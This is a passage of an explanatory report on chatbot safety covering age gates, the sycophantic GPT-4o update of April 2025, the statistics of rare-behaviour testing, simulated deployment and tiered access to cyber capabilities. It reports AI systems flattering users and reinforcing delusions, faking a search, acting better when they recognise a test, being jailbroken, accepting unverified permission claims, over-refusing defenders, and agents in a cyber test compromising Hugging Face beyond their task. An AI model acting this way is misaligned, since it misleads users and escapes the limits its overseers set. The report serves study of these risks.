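A fall in use is weaker evidence of reduced harm for chatbots than for pornography. The pornography laws aim to stop minors from seeing the material at all, so less viewing by minors is close to the intended result. Most chatbot use is harmless, so a gate can reduce use without making anyone safer.

Teenagers may stay on a social network such as Snapchat because their friends are there, but they can use a chatbot without their friends. They might therefore find a chatbot easier to give up, but also easier to replace. Because chatbots help with homework and searches, pupils have a practical reason to find another one, and parents may be more willing to help them get around the gate.

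An article in Tech Policy Press warns that age checks could push children towards foreign chatbots or open models on their own computers, which may have weaker safeguards. The article is by self-described sceptics of age-check laws, and its warning is based on pornography sites, not on data about chatbots. The concern is still reasonable, because a chatbot with fewer safeguards could do more harm in less time.

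The Australian surveys asked about chatbots only as a possible substitute for social media. eSafety found no significant change in how often children used chatbots. In the survey by Barnes and colleagues, between 23% and 40% of each age group said they were spending less time with AI companions, and between 8% and 12% said more. Children do not seem to have moved from social media to chatbots in large numbers, but most of them had not left social media. The answers do not show where children would go if they lost access to a chatbot.

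### What supporters and critics can claim

Supporters can point out that even an imperfect gate has some effect. In the American study, viewing time fell by a tenth, although half of it had been on sites that ignored the law. The Australian results may reflect weak enforcement more than a flaw in the idea, since many children kept their accounts because nobody asked their age. A legal duty gives the regulator a way to change that, and eSafety was already investigating several large platforms by August 2026, according to Biometric Update's *No age checks for half of Australian kids*. The law's future was less certain by October, when EconoTimes' *eSafety Survey Finds Lower Share of Children With Restricted Accounts* (2026) reported that courts would hear challenges to it in November.

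A law can also change what people regard as normal. The share of Australian children who thought most people their age used social media fell from 85.1% to 74.0%, and fewer parents felt pressure to allow what other parents allowed. eSafety acknowledges that publicity about the law may explain this shift. Low compliance among 14- and 15-year-olds suggests the shift had not yet changed behaviour much in that group. Barnes and colleagues suggest the effect could be greater on younger children who have not started using social media, but it would take years to appear.

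Measured displacement supports the critics of gating, at least for pornography. Critics also object that everyone has to give up some privacy so that a service can identify minors. Lueks and colleagues argue that the harm from unrestricted access has to be weighed against the harm from restricting it, including the loss of information and contact with others. The Phoenix Center, a Washington think tank, argues that the American laws may restrict adults' free speech more than they restrict minors' access, because minors are "especially adept" at using VPNs.

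The Australian surveys do not support that last claim. In eSafety's survey, only 7.4% of the children who kept an account said they had used a VPN to do so, and VPN use among under-16s was even lower in the other survey. But most did not need a VPN, and stricter checks could change that.

Critics also have some evidence for the risk of false reassurance. Among children who had recently used social media, the share whose parents did not know about it rose from 23.3% before the law to 33.3% afterwards. Some children may have started hiding their use, and some parents may have assumed the law had ended it. Media coverage may also have made parents unusually attentive just before the law took effect. Whatever the reason, parents who do not know their child is using social media are less likely to notice when something goes wrong.

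### A study that could settle the question

A convincing study would follow young people instead of accounts, because a closed account can't show what its owner does next. Independent researchers could recruit teenagers in many regions before a chatbot company introduced an age gate. The company would then introduce it in a random half of the regions, and in the rest a year later. With the families' consent, software on the teenagers' devices would record which chatbots they used, including any they moved to. The researchers would compare distress, sleep and self-harm between the two groups, and also schoolwork, since some teenagers would lose useful help. A third group of regions could receive a teen version of the chatbot, to test whether it works better than exclusion.

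OpenAI's introduction of age prediction offered a rough version of this experiment, because European teenagers still did not have it months after American teenagers began to receive it. The order was not random, but researchers could have surveyed teenagers in both regions and compared how their wellbeing changed.

Measuring an effect on rare harms would require a very large study. Suppose one teenager in 100 needs hospital treatment for self-harm each year, and a gate prevents a tenth of these cases. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference, researchers would need about 148,000 teenagers in each group, and more if they assigned whole regions instead of individuals. Detecting a difference of 0.1 standard deviations on a distress questionnaire would take only about 1,600 in each group. The study could therefore use questionnaires for common problems and anonymised hospital records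 for rare ones.

Australia's evaluation already includes several of these elements. According to eSafety's *Social Media Minimum Age Evaluation* (2026), it follows children who were aged 10 to 16 at the start for more than two years. It combines surveys with smartphone tracking and official records. eSafety's *Social media age restrictions evaluation* lists exposure to online harm and seeking help among the outcomes. But Australia's law took effect nationwide on one day, leaving no region for comparison. A chatbot company could avoid that problem by introducing its gate in stages.

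## How can a harmful behaviour reach millions before anyone has measured it?

A company can replace the model behind a chatbot for all its users within two days, and neither the country gate nor the age gate checks the new model. Someone who passed both checks last year gets the update the next time they open the app, often without knowing anything has changed. If the update has made the model more harmful, the harmful behaviour reaches all admitted users at about the same time.

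Companies test updates before release, but a fault can still get through. Testers may be looking for other dangers, such as help with weapons. The company may count users' approval as success, although people can like an answer that is bad for them. A behaviour that occurs once in 100,000 conversations will probably not appear in a test of 10,000. A harm that builds up over months cannot appear in a week-long trial.

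### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

OpenAI began releasing an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT, on Thursday, April 24, 2025, and finished the next day. The new version was noticeably more sycophantic. Besides flattering people, it validated their doubts, fuelled anger, urged impulsive actions and reinforced negative emotions, according to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025). ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users, according to OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* (2025). Neither account gives the number who used the new version, but even a tenth of ChatGPT's weekly users would be 50 million people.

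The fault came from training. OpenAI refines its models through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers to a prompt, OpenAI scores them using several *reward signals*, and training makes high-scoring answers more likely. These signals may measure whether an answer is correct, safe or popular with users. In this update, OpenAI added a signal based on the thumbs-up and thumbs-down buttons in ChatGPT, along with changes involving memory and fresher data.

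Each change had looked beneficial on its own. OpenAI's early view was that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had limited sycophancy. The thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings probably made the model more sycophantic, because users sometimes favour agreeable answers. ChatGPT's memory of a user also made this worse in some cases, although OpenAI had no evidence that it generally did.

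Before the launch, OpenAI ran the model on fixed sets of test prompts, and the results generally looked good. The safety tests that could block a launch dealt mostly with malicious users, though OpenAI also checked answers on subjects such as suicide and health. None of the launch tests measured sycophancy. OpenAI researchers were studying related problems, including emotional reliance, but their work was not part of the launch process.

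OpenAI also ran an A/B test, giving a small number of users the new version and comparing their ratings and usage with those of other users. The users who received the new version seemed to like it. Some of the company's expert testers, who spend time talking to each new model, said that its behaviour "felt" slightly off. They were more concerned about tone and style, and did not name sycophancy as the problem. OpenAI chose the favourable numbers over their unease and launched the update, a decision it later called "the wrong call".

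The company had relied on users' approval both to train the model and to test it. If people like flattery, training on their ratings will make a model more flattering, and an A/B test will then show that they like the result. A tester could have found the fault in Grok's edit button with one photograph, but sycophancy is harder to catch because a single flattering answer may look merely friendly.

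OpenAI watched how people used the new version over the weekend. By Sunday it concluded that the model was not behaving as intended, and late that night it changed the system prompt, the standing instructions the model receives with each conversation. On Monday, April 28, it began restoring the earlier version, which took about 24 hours. The update was therefore live for about five days, from the start of its release to the end of the rollback. OpenAI had not properly announced the update because it expected the change to be subtle.

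In its second account, OpenAI promised to add sycophancy tests to its launch process and to let problems such as deception or an unsuitable personality block a launch even if the A/B tests looked good. It also said it would give more weight to expert testers, try some updates on volunteers first and announce even small changes.

Willison (2025), a software developer who had found OpenAI's first account thin, compared the second to a good post-mortem of a service outage, but the second account left out the size of the harm. *GPT-4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, a critical commentary, cites a Rolling Stone article about people whose delusions ChatGPT had reinforced, and points out that this was happening before the update. Its author wanted to know how often it happened, but neither of OpenAI's accounts gives a rate.

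### What later system cards measure

OpenAI's *GPT-5 System Card*, the company's August 2025 report on its safety tests of the new model, lists less sycophancy among the model's advances. According to the card's figures, quoted in *GPT-5s Are Alive*, the sycophancy score on fixed prompts resembling real conversations fell from 0.145 for the most recent GPT-4o to 0.052 for the main GPT-5 model. In early A/B tests, the prevalence of sycophancy fell by 69% among free users and 75% among paying users.

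The more important change was that OpenAI now used its small A/B trials to measure sycophancy as well as user approval. But the percentage fall it reported does not show how many conversations were still sycophantic. OpenAI also made the comparison with the latest GPT-4o, not the version it had withdrawn in April.

OpenAI later created further tests, including one for emotional reliance. Its *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card*, from October 2025, uses them to compare the default model of August 15 with the one that replaced it on October 3. People had therefore used both models before OpenAI published the results.

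A model can be released even after tests show a bad result. OpenAI's *GPT-5.1* card reports that the model's faster version did slightly worse than the October model on mental health and emotional reliance, and OpenAI released it anyway. The card also includes early measurements of undesirable answers during A/B tests. Most published results still come from fixed prompts, including those in OpenAI's *GPT-5.5 System Card* (2026), except where it says otherwise.

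Users' approval still influenced OpenAI after it began measuring sycophancy. When GPT-5 replaced GPT-4o in August 2025, many people complained that it had forgotten their rapport, according to *LLM Spirals of Delusion* (2026). Sam Altman first brought GPT-4o back for paying users, and in October he promised a version of ChatGPT with more of the personality people had liked. A company can reverse an update fairly easily after five days, but after a year some users may have become attached to the behaviour it wants to remove.

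### Why rare behaviours escape small tests

The sycophancy of April 2025 was common enough for OpenAI to recognise it within days. A rare behaviour can go unnoticed for much longer. Suppose a harmful behaviour occurs in 1 of every 100,000 conversations, and a company tests 10,000 conversations like those people really have. Each one has a 0.99999 chance of being free of the behaviour, so the chance that all of them are is:

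0.99999^10,000 ≈ 0.90

The company has a 90% chance of missing the harmful behaviour in testing. If it then releases the model and people hold 100 million conversations a day, the behaviour will occur about 1,000 times a day.

The *rule of three* gives the highest rate that a clean test leaves plausible. If testers find no cases in *n* trials, the true rate may still be as high as about 3/*n*, at 95% confidence. The rule comes from asking which rate *p* would produce a clean test only 5% of the time:

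(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The 3 appears because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is very close to −3. The table applies both calculations to tests of different sizes.

| Conversations tested | Chance of missing a 1-in-100,000 behaviour | Highest plausible rate after a clean test | Cases a day at that rate, among 100 million conversations |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 99% | 3 in 1,000 | 300,000 |
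| 10,000 | 90% | 3 in 10,000 | 30,000 |
| 100,000 | 37% | 3 in 100,000 | 3,000 |
| 300,000 | 5% | 1 in 100,000 | 1,000 |
| 1 million | Under 0.01% | 3 in 1 million | 300 |

These figures hold only if the test resembles real use and the reviewer recognises every case. If the reviewing software catches only half of them, the limit doubles to 6/*n*. If it also wrongly flags 1 in 1,000 harmless conversations, it would produce about 300 false alarms in 300,000 conversations, alongside one or two real cases.

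Testers can find a rare behaviour more quickly by writing prompts designed to provoke it. Their success shows that the behaviour is possible, but not how often ordinary users will encounter it.

It takes even more conversations to discover that an update has made a rare behaviour more common. To have an 80% chance of detecting a rise from 1 to 2 cases in 100,000, a company would need about 2.4 million conversations with the old model and as many with the new one. A company could learn from a small A/B test that people like an update but miss that it has doubled the rate of a dangerous answer.

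### Forecasting from small samples

A model can answer the same prompt differently each time, so a prompt it refuses in a test may later produce dangerous instructions. In *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025) used this variation to predict failures that had not yet occurred. The researchers, most of them at Anthropic, estimated the probability that a prompt would produce a harmful answer, rather than recording only whether it had.

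As people try more prompts, the worst of them is likely to have a higher chance of producing a harmful response. The researchers found that this chance usually grows in a regular way. Suppose, with invented numbers, that the worst of 100 prompts produces a harmful response once in 100,000,000 attempts, and the worst of 1,000 does so once in 10,000. The number of zeros has halved, from eight to four. If it halves again with each tenfold increase in prompts, the worst of 10,000 will produce a harmful response once in 100 attempts, and the worst of 100,000 once in 10. A company that stopped testing after 1,000 prompts would probably have seen only refusals.

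The researchers converted each probability *p* into a score, −log(−log *p*). The highest scores lie roughly on a straight line when plotted against the logarithm of the number of prompts. They fitted the line to the ten highest scores in a small test and extended it to a larger number of prompts.

Researchers tested a forecasting method on requests for instructions for 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 prompts to predict the highest probability of a harmful answer among 90,000, 86% of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true probability. Across all the test sizes and models they tried, the figure was 72%. The method gave too low a probability in 34% of cases, compared with 72% for a simpler statistical model. A forecast that is too low could persuade a company to release a dangerous model.

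A factor of ten is a wide margin, and with only ten scores, luck can affect the line. The researchers also assumed that prompts after release would resemble those in the test, but people who want to misuse a model change their prompts until something works. The method requires testers to decide which behaviour to look for, so OpenAI could not have forecast GPT-4o's rate of sycophancy from launch tests that did not measure it.

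Researchers also want realistic examples of a rare behaviour so they can study when it occurs. *PosteriorBench* (2026) compares ways of training a model to generate them. None of the earlier training methods did better than a simple baseline, which samples answers until it has collected enough genuine examples and then trains the model on those. If the behaviour occurs once in a million answers, collecting each example takes a million attempts on average.

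### Simulating a release

A company with an existing chatbot can also replay old conversations with a new model. Williams, Sheahan and colleagues (2026) tested this at OpenAI in *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment*. They took real ChatGPT conversations, removed identifying details, cut each one off after a user message and had the new model write the next answer. Another model then graded the answers for 20 kinds of misbehaviour, such as sexual content or deceiving the user about the use of a tool. After the release, the researchers graded real conversations the same way to check the forecast. They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026.

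When the rate of some forbidden content rose or fell by a factor of at least 1.5, the simulation had predicted the direction correctly 92% of the time. Predictions based on OpenAI's usual set of difficult prompts were correct 54% of the time, little better than chance.

The exact rates were harder to predict. For GPT-5.4, the simulation did no better overall than assuming each behaviour would stay as common as it had been with the previous model. The worst error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had run a search. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, but the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of the error to differences between their test software and the live service, and engineers may be able to remove those differences.

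Old conversations are useful for testing because they look real. A model that recognises a test may behave better than usual, and most tests are easy to recognise. When Williams and colleagues asked a model to identify tests, it classified at least 98.9% of the conversations in each traditional test as tests, but only 5.4% of real conversations. The rate for simulated conversations was much closer to that for real ones.

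The simulation is still likely to miss very rare failures. Williams and colleagues give the example of a catastrophe that occurs once in 10 million conversations. A simulation of 1 million conversations again has a 90% chance of missing it, but at 100 million conversations a day it would happen ten times a day. The method also does not follow a delusion as the user and the chatbot build on each other's messages, because the new model writes only one answer in each conversation. Early experiments with several turns did not noticeably improve the forecasts, but those forecasts concerned faults in the model's answers, not effects on users.

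Outsiders can make rougher forecasts without OpenAI's data. Williams and colleagues repeated the exercise with WildChat, a public collection of conversations from 2023 and 2024. The average forecast was off by a factor of 2.4, compared with 1.75 when they used recent ChatGPT conversations.

Smaller simulations can catch common faults quickly. *Screen Before You Serve* (2026) reports that developers of customer-service agents ran batches of 100 simulated conversations in under ten minutes and found failures in how the agents used other software. By the rule of three, 100 conversations without a failure could still miss a fault that occurs in 3% of conversations. The developers replaced some of the software with imitations, so they did not test what the agents would do to live systems.

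### Harms that take months to appear

Even a perfect forecast of what a model will say would not show how months of use affect people. *How AI and Human Behaviors Shape Psychosocial Effects of Chatbot Use* (Fang, Liu and colleagues, 2025) reports a four-week study by researchers from OpenAI and the MIT Media Lab, in which 981 adults used GPT-4o in ChatGPT for about five minutes a day. The researchers randomly assigned each person to one of nine groups, which combined text, a neutral voice or a more expressive voice with personal, non-personal or freely chosen topics.

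People who spent more time with the chatbot each day ended the month lonelier, more emotionally dependent on it and less sociable, even after the researchers adjusted for their starting levels. But the participants chose how long to talk, so increasing loneliness may have led some of them to use it more. Voice users did better than text users who spent the same time, but the advantage shrank with heavier use.

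Participants overall became slightly less lonely and socialised slightly less. The trial had no group without a chatbot, so the season could explain both changes. *Investigating Affective Use and Emotional Well-being on ChatGPT* (2025) lists the trial's preregistered questions, which compare types of chatbot and conversation, so the trial was not designed to show whether people are better off without ChatGPT. The results appeared in March 2025, ten months after GPT-4o arrived in ChatGPT and a month before the sycophantic update.

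A later trial shows how early approval can mislead. Kirk, Davidson and colleagues (2025), in *Neural steering vectors reveal dose and exposure-dependent impacts of human-AI relationships*, adjusted an open-weight model to range from cold and formal to warm and eager for a relationship. For four weeks, 2,028 British adults talked to one of five versions every weekday. In the first conversation, the warm versions scored 11 points higher than the cold ones on a 100-point scale of how engaging they were, but by the twentieth they scored only 4 points higher.

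Meanwhile, participants became sadder about ending their conversations, especially with the warm versions. Four weeks of use did not detectably improve their psychological or social health. An A/B test lasting a few days would have shown the warm model's early lead but not the later decline or the growing attachment.

Experimental evidence on the effects of sycophancy over several weeks came even later, 13 months after OpenAI released and withdrew its update. In *Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying*, Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues (2026) assigned 1,364 Americans to a sycophantic, neutral or challenging chatbot, or to none, for three weeks. Those with the sycophantic chatbot were slightly less satisfied with their social interactions than those with the neutral one, rating their satisfaction 5.51 out of 7 compared with 5.70. They did not spend less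 time with other people. In a separate experiment, 500 people tried all three chatbots without labels, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one.

In *AI Deactivation Reduces Loneliness and Increases Social Interaction*, Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2026) paid 625 regular ChatGPT users to give up AI assistants for either 14 days or one day between May and July 2026, and blocked 36 services in their browsers. The two-week group became less lonely than the one-day group by 0.10 standard deviations, a small difference, and met more people in person. Their emotional state did not change. Most participants used ChatGPT mainly for practical tasks, and some said they had asked family or colleagues for help instead.

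Three problems make the result less certain, even though participants were randomly assigned. About 14% of the two-week group and 26% of the one-day group dropped out before the final survey. Nearly a fifth of those who remained in the two-week group had not fully complied. Participants also knew how long they had been asked to give up AI, which may have influenced their answers. The study still provides evidence about ordinary use, but it appeared four years after ChatGPT opened to the public.

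Other studies found benefits or no effect. In *AI Companions Reduce Loneliness* (2024), loneliness fell after each daily session during a week of use. *AI for Proactive Mental Health* (2026) found that people who used an app built for wellbeing had more positive emotions after six weeks than a control group. *A Longitudinal Randomized Control Study of Companion Chatbot Use* (2025) compared three weeks with the companion chatbot Replika with three weeks of games. The trial had 183 participants and found no overall effect on loneliness or relationships, according to a summary in *AI Companions as Hyper Attachment and Caregiving Targets* (2026). The average effect of a few weeks' use therefore seems small, and its direction may depend on the product.

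A small average harm can hide severe harm to a few people. Even if none of the 981 people in the OpenAI and MIT trial had come to serious harm, the true rate could still be as high as about 3 in 1,000, by the rule of three. Among 500 million users, that would be 1.5 million people.

Longer studies lose participants. *Living with AI Companions* (2026) surveyed 1,182 Character.AI users, but only 439 replied to a follow-up about a year later. It links sustained companionship with lower wellbeing, but it did not assign anyone to use a chatbot, and those who replied may differ from those who did not. The product also changes during a study. OpenAI released five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year in ChatGPT, so a year-long study could not have described the effects of any single version.

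### What only real use can reveal

OpenAI replies that tests before release will never catch everything, which is much the same case Shevlane and colleagues make for monitoring. The company gave an example in its account of the GPT-4o update. By 2025, people were using ChatGPT for deeply personal advice much more than a year earlier. A company that had designed its tests around the earlier pattern would have paid too little attention to such conversations.

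Rare behaviours are hard to measure before release, because only a released system has enough conversations. If a company reviews 300,000 random conversations a day, it will find a 1-in-100,000 behaviour about three times a day. After 30 days it will have about 90 cases, enough to estimate the rate to within about 20%. But if people have 100 million conversations with the system each day, the behaviour will have occurred about 30,000 times in those 30 days. Simulation shortens this delay for the next model, but it uses conversations that people have already had with the previous one.

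Monitoring also has gaps. A user who has become dependent on a chatbot may look like a satisfied customer in the usage figures. The simulation study excluded temporary chats and users who had not let OpenAI use their data for improvements, so it may have missed some of the most private conversations. OpenAI published its estimates of how many users showed signs of psychosis or suicidal planning in October 2025, nearly three years after ChatGPT launched.

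The need to learn from real use does not justify giving everyone an update within two days. OpenAI had tried the April update on a small group, and if it had measured sycophancy there, it might have found the problem before the launch. When a harm is too rare or too slow to show up in any small trial, some people will encounter it before the company knows about it. The company still decides how many people are exposed, for instance by using a staged release, and whether to tell them that the model has changed.

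## What could be gated instead of country and age?

A company can block a behaviour for every user, limit a dangerous capability to people it has vetted, or release a new version gradually, starting with a small group and admitting more people as the evidence improves. OpenAI and Anthropic already do all three to some extent, mostly to prevent cyberattacks and the development of biological weapons.

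### Blocking a behaviour or removing a feature

Refusals and filters are applied to each request, so a user who keeps rewording a request may eventually get through. Rewording doesn't work when the feature itself is turned off, but harmless uses are lost too. If engineers have turned off memory between sessions, no wording will make a chatbot bring up what a user confessed last month, but it also won't remember the user's nut allergy. X could have removed Grok's edit button in the same way. Harassers could not then have used it, however they worded their requests, but people with harmless edits would have lost it too.

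Romantic role-play is harder to switch off because it can develop in any conversation. Character.AI could close its open-ended character chats to minors, but a general chatbot has no separate romance feature to remove. Its developer has to train the model to decline romantic role-play or use a filter that checks the whole conversation.

A filter can send a request to a less capable model instead of refusing it. In June 2026, Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 to the public with classifiers, separate AI systems that look for requests about cybersecurity, biology and chemistry, and for attempts to copy the model. When a classifier flags a request, such as a biology student's question, the older and less capable Claude Opus 4.8 answers it and the user sees a notice.

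These safeguards triggered in fewer than 5% of sessions. In a million sessions, that could still mean nearly 50,000 flagged sessions. If 100 of the million were malicious and the classifiers caught every one, about 499 in every 500 flagged sessions would have come from someone with no bad intent. Anthropic accepted flagging harmless sessions to release the model sooner, and deliberately rerouted most biology and chemistry requests for the time being.

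The opposite error is a *jailbreak*, a wording that gets a request past the safeguards. Outside testers spent more than 1,000 hours on Fable 5 without finding one that worked on nearly everything, although the UK's AI Security Institute made progress towards one in a short trial. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) reports that GPT-6 Astra refused 91.5% of the requests in a set of cyber jailbreak tests, up from 59% for GPT-5.6 Sol. If each attempt had an independent 8.5% chance of success, someone who tried ten times would have about a 60% chance of getting past the model's own refusals at least once. OpenAI's separate classifiers and monitoring would then have to catch the answer.

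Experts generally think filtering helps. *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024) reports a survey of 76 experts on 27 safety measures. Between 51% and 84% agreed that filtering inputs and outputs would reduce risk, depending on the kind of risk. Filtering was among the eight measures the survey listed as priorities, while staged release and identity screening were not. These are opinions, and the survey assumed that companies would carry out each measure well and under competent supervision.

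A safety filter can protect a user only if the company runs it during the conversation and acts on the results. After Allan Brooks's conversations with ChatGPT had ended, Adler ran OpenAI's published safety classifiers on the transcripts, and they repeatedly flagged ChatGPT's messages.

Filters for hacking also cannot reliably distinguish criminals from testers whom a server's owner has hired to break in, because the two groups can make identical requests. A user may claim to have permission, but the model cannot check this. According to Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for its September models, Claude Mythos 5.1 accepts such claims somewhat more readily than the company's Opus 5 model. To tell the two groups apart, the company needs evidence from outside the conversation.

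### From structured access to a three-tier proposal

*Structured Access* (Shevlane, 2022) provided the theory for this approach. Under structured access, people can use an AI system without getting a copy of it. The developer keeps the model on its own computers and limits both how people use it and whether they can modify or reproduce it. Each kind of limit depends on the other. For example, a rule against using the model for medical diagnosis is hard to enforce if a user can download the model and retrain it.

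Shevlane compared a developer that hosts its model to a laboratory that prints DNA to order. The laboratory can screen each order for dangerous sequences, but a customer with a printer at home can print any sequence. A developer that hosts its model can give different users different access, monitor what they do and withdraw a capability that turns out to be harmful. Withholding part of the software is a poor substitute. Microsoft researchers published a chatbot without the code that made it produce text, because its answers were often offensive. Users either could not run it or found replacement code online and could use the full chatbot.

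Shevlane's main example was GPT-3, the language model that OpenAI offered from 2020. OpenAI classified proposed uses as generally safe, prohibited or subject to case-by-case review. It did not want outside developers to build open-ended chatbots with the model, but it would probably have accepted a chatbot that answered only mathematics questions. OpenAI released its own open-ended chatbot, ChatGPT, to the public in November 2022.

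One objection to structured access is that it gives developers a great deal of power. Shevlane answered that governments or independent bodies could set the rules, and that publishing a model gives people freedom to use it but no say in how others use it. This answer depends on someone setting those rules. Two years later, *AI Safety Frameworks Should Include Procedure for Model Access Decisions* (Kembery and Reed, 2024) found that companies' decisions about model access were ad hoc and opaque. OpenAI's framework, for instance, mentioned restricting dangerous models to trusted parties but did not define who qualified.

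Kembery and Reed wanted each company to publish a grid with groups of users on one side and kinds of access on the other, such as a chat window, the right to retrain the model or a full copy of it. The company would test the risk of each combination and commit in advance to the conditions for granting or revoking access. They also warned that excessive caution can delay safety research and leave fewer people making decisions about powerful AI.

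Toh and Jain (2026), in *A Multi-Tiered AI Accessibility Model (MAIAM)*, a proposal from September 2026, would take the decision away from companies altogether. An independent body, such as a national AI safety institute, would certify each system for one of three tiers:

- **Learning:** systems of deliberately limited ability that anyone could use anonymously or download
- **Exploration:** more capable systems for research and business, with registration, identity checks and monitoring that tighten as capability rises
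- **Frontier:** the most capable systems, open only to vetted organisations for approved purposes, with full records of use

The body would rate a system on capability, autonomy, the consequences of failure in its field, and its purpose and safety record. The highest rating would determine the system's tier. A small model that explains fractions would be in the lowest tier, but it would move to the highest if a bank let it trade unsupervised for long periods.

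Nobody has tried the scheme, and its curves relating risk to access are illustrations not based on data. Applied strictly, it would also bar ordinary users from the strongest chatbots they can use today, because it puts every frontier model in the highest tier, whatever the user wants it for. OpenAI and Anthropic instead restrict access to some abilities of a single model. A teenager or a shopkeeper can use the model for essays and invoices, but the company gives only a few users access to its hacking skills.

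### How OpenAI and Anthropic divide up one model

On September 1, 2026, OpenAI rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cybersecurity, the first model it had given that rating. With the right tools, Astra could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and work out how to exploit them without a person guiding each step. OpenAI released the model within days but kept its advanced cyber abilities from the public. Campus Technology's *OpenAI's Astra Model Reaches Critical Cyber Threshold* (2026) reports that the public version will review and patch code but will not write an exploit that demonstrates a flaw.

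Full access went to a small group of testers. Fortune (2026) reported that these included the US government and organisations that protect critical infrastructure, but OpenAI declined to name the organisations. Approved security workers can apply for wider access through the Daybreak programme. Its Blue tier relaxes the safeguards on general models for defensive work, and its Red tier offers models trained for security research. On November 5, OpenAI began offering selected Red customers GPT-6 Cyber, a version of Astra built to find and exploit flaws, according to CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating*.

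Anthropic's Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1 have identical weights, but Fable has stronger safeguards and is open to the public, while Mythos is for vetted people and organisations. The vetting is specific to a field. In June, Anthropic planned to lift the biology and chemistry safeguards for vetted biologists but keep the cyber safeguards. Anthropic's *Expanding the Cyber Verification Program* (2026) divided access for security teams into three further tiers in October. The arrangement continued with Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2, which Anthropic's *Announcements* dates to November 9.

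| Version | Who can use it | Cybersecurity work |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra, public version | Paying ChatGPT users and API customers | Reviews and patches code; refuses to write exploits |
| General OpenAI models through Daybreak Blue | Approved defenders | Fewer safeguards on defensive work |
| GPT-6 Cyber through Daybreak Red | Approved organisations, and individuals by invitation | Finds flaws and writes exploits for authorised work |
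| Claude Fable 5.1 | The public | Can look for flaws in source code; blocks most other cyber work |
| Claude Mythos 5.1 | Vetted organisations and individuals | The same model with some of the blocks lifted |

OpenAI's *Expanding Daybreak as the Cyber Defense Window Narrows* (2026) reports how often the previous generation of models complied with a set of advanced requests, such as bypassing a login. The public version of GPT-5.6 Sol complied 1.5% of the time, the same model in the Blue tier 2.0%, and GPT-5.6-Cyber in the Red tier 95.0%. Vetting alone therefore changed almost nothing for these requests. Blue users had fewer outside filters, but the model still refused nearly all the requests, while OpenAI had trained GPT-5.6-Cyber not to refuse them. OpenAI designed and ran this test, which measured how often the models complied, not how well.

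### What vetting costs, and what it misses

Vetting is far more intrusive than asking for a birth date. According to Atom Heart Magazine's *OpenAI lancia GPT-6 Cyber*, an individual researcher who wants GPT-6 Cyber needs an invitation, an identity check that confirms a live person is present, suitable professional credentials, a legal declaration and a physical security key. The key protects trusted accounts from takeover. OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber*, which describes an earlier programme, prohibits even vetted users from stealing data, deploying malware or testing systems without permission.

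Monitoring also reduces privacy. In June, Anthropic began keeping all prompts and answers from its most capable models for 30 days, so that it could detect attacks spread over many requests. Business customers objected. Metz reports in *Anthropic introduces zero data retention option for firms using advanced AI* that in November the company introduced a system that lets these customers store the records on their own cloud services and keep the encryption keys. Anthropic's software scans the records and alerts both Anthropic and the customer to a possible attack, but Anthropic cannot open the conversations. This protects the customer's secrets but leaves the customer to investigate its own staff.

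Defenders complain that the safeguards hold them back. Axios' *OpenAI gives cyber defenders a less-restricted new model* (2026) reports that many have met high refusal rates across the leading models. According to The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI opens GPT-6 Cyber to Daybreak Red customers*, some researchers say the limits on the Blue tier put them at a disadvantage against attackers who use open-weight models with the guardrails removed. They have a point, because refusing a defender doesn't slow an attacker who has his own copy of another model. Toh and Jain cite research that removed the safety training from an open model for less than $200 of computing. But the argument weakens as hosted models get further ahead of open ones, because attackers then have more to gain from getting into the restricted model.

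Large organisations also find it easier to qualify. A bank has managed devices and lawyers to sign declarations, but a volunteer who maintains widely used free software may have neither. OpenAI is backing a $1 billion programme to subsidise access for public agencies and essential services with limited resources, according to IBTimes Australia's *OpenAI Releases GPT-6 Cyber to Vetted Security Teams*. Subsidies do not help applicants in excluded countries. In early September, Mythos 5.1 was available only to certain US organisations, according to eWeek's *Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1* (2026), so Anthropic had restricted its trusted access by country.

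Even perfect vetting of users would not stop a model from exceeding its instructions. In July 2026, OpenAI agents taking a cybersecurity test compromised the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, although no malicious user had asked them to. OpenAI later built tests with decoy targets based on the incident. GPT-5.6 Sol, running without its usual safeguards, tried to reach the decoys in 56% of tests, and Astra did so in none. Because of this risk, OpenAI trains its models to stay within the authorised task and monitors what they do.

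### Why emotional harms have no such tiers

OpenAI and Anthropic test how their models respond to suicidal users, but they do not sort people into tiers for emotional risk as they do for hacking. Some of this difference is justified. A security researcher has a legitimate need for a working exploit, and an employer can confirm the job, but hardly anyone has a legitimate need for a chatbot that confirms their delusions. When no group needs a behaviour, the company should remove it for everyone.

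Credentials are also weak evidence of emotional vulnerability. In cybersecurity, the company worries about what the user intends to do to others, and a professional record is some evidence of that. The person at risk from a flattering chatbot is usually the user, and even checking medical histories would miss many vulnerable people.

Other reasons have less to do with safety. OpenAI sees defensive cybersecurity as a critical source of revenue, according to Fortune, so building a tier for defenders gains it customers. Exploits are also easier to measure than influence campaigns, because a test program either breaks into the target or does not. Anthropic tested whether a version of Mythos 5.1 without safeguards could run influence campaigns, and it scored within the range the company associates with a higher level of concern. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the targets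 were simulated people.

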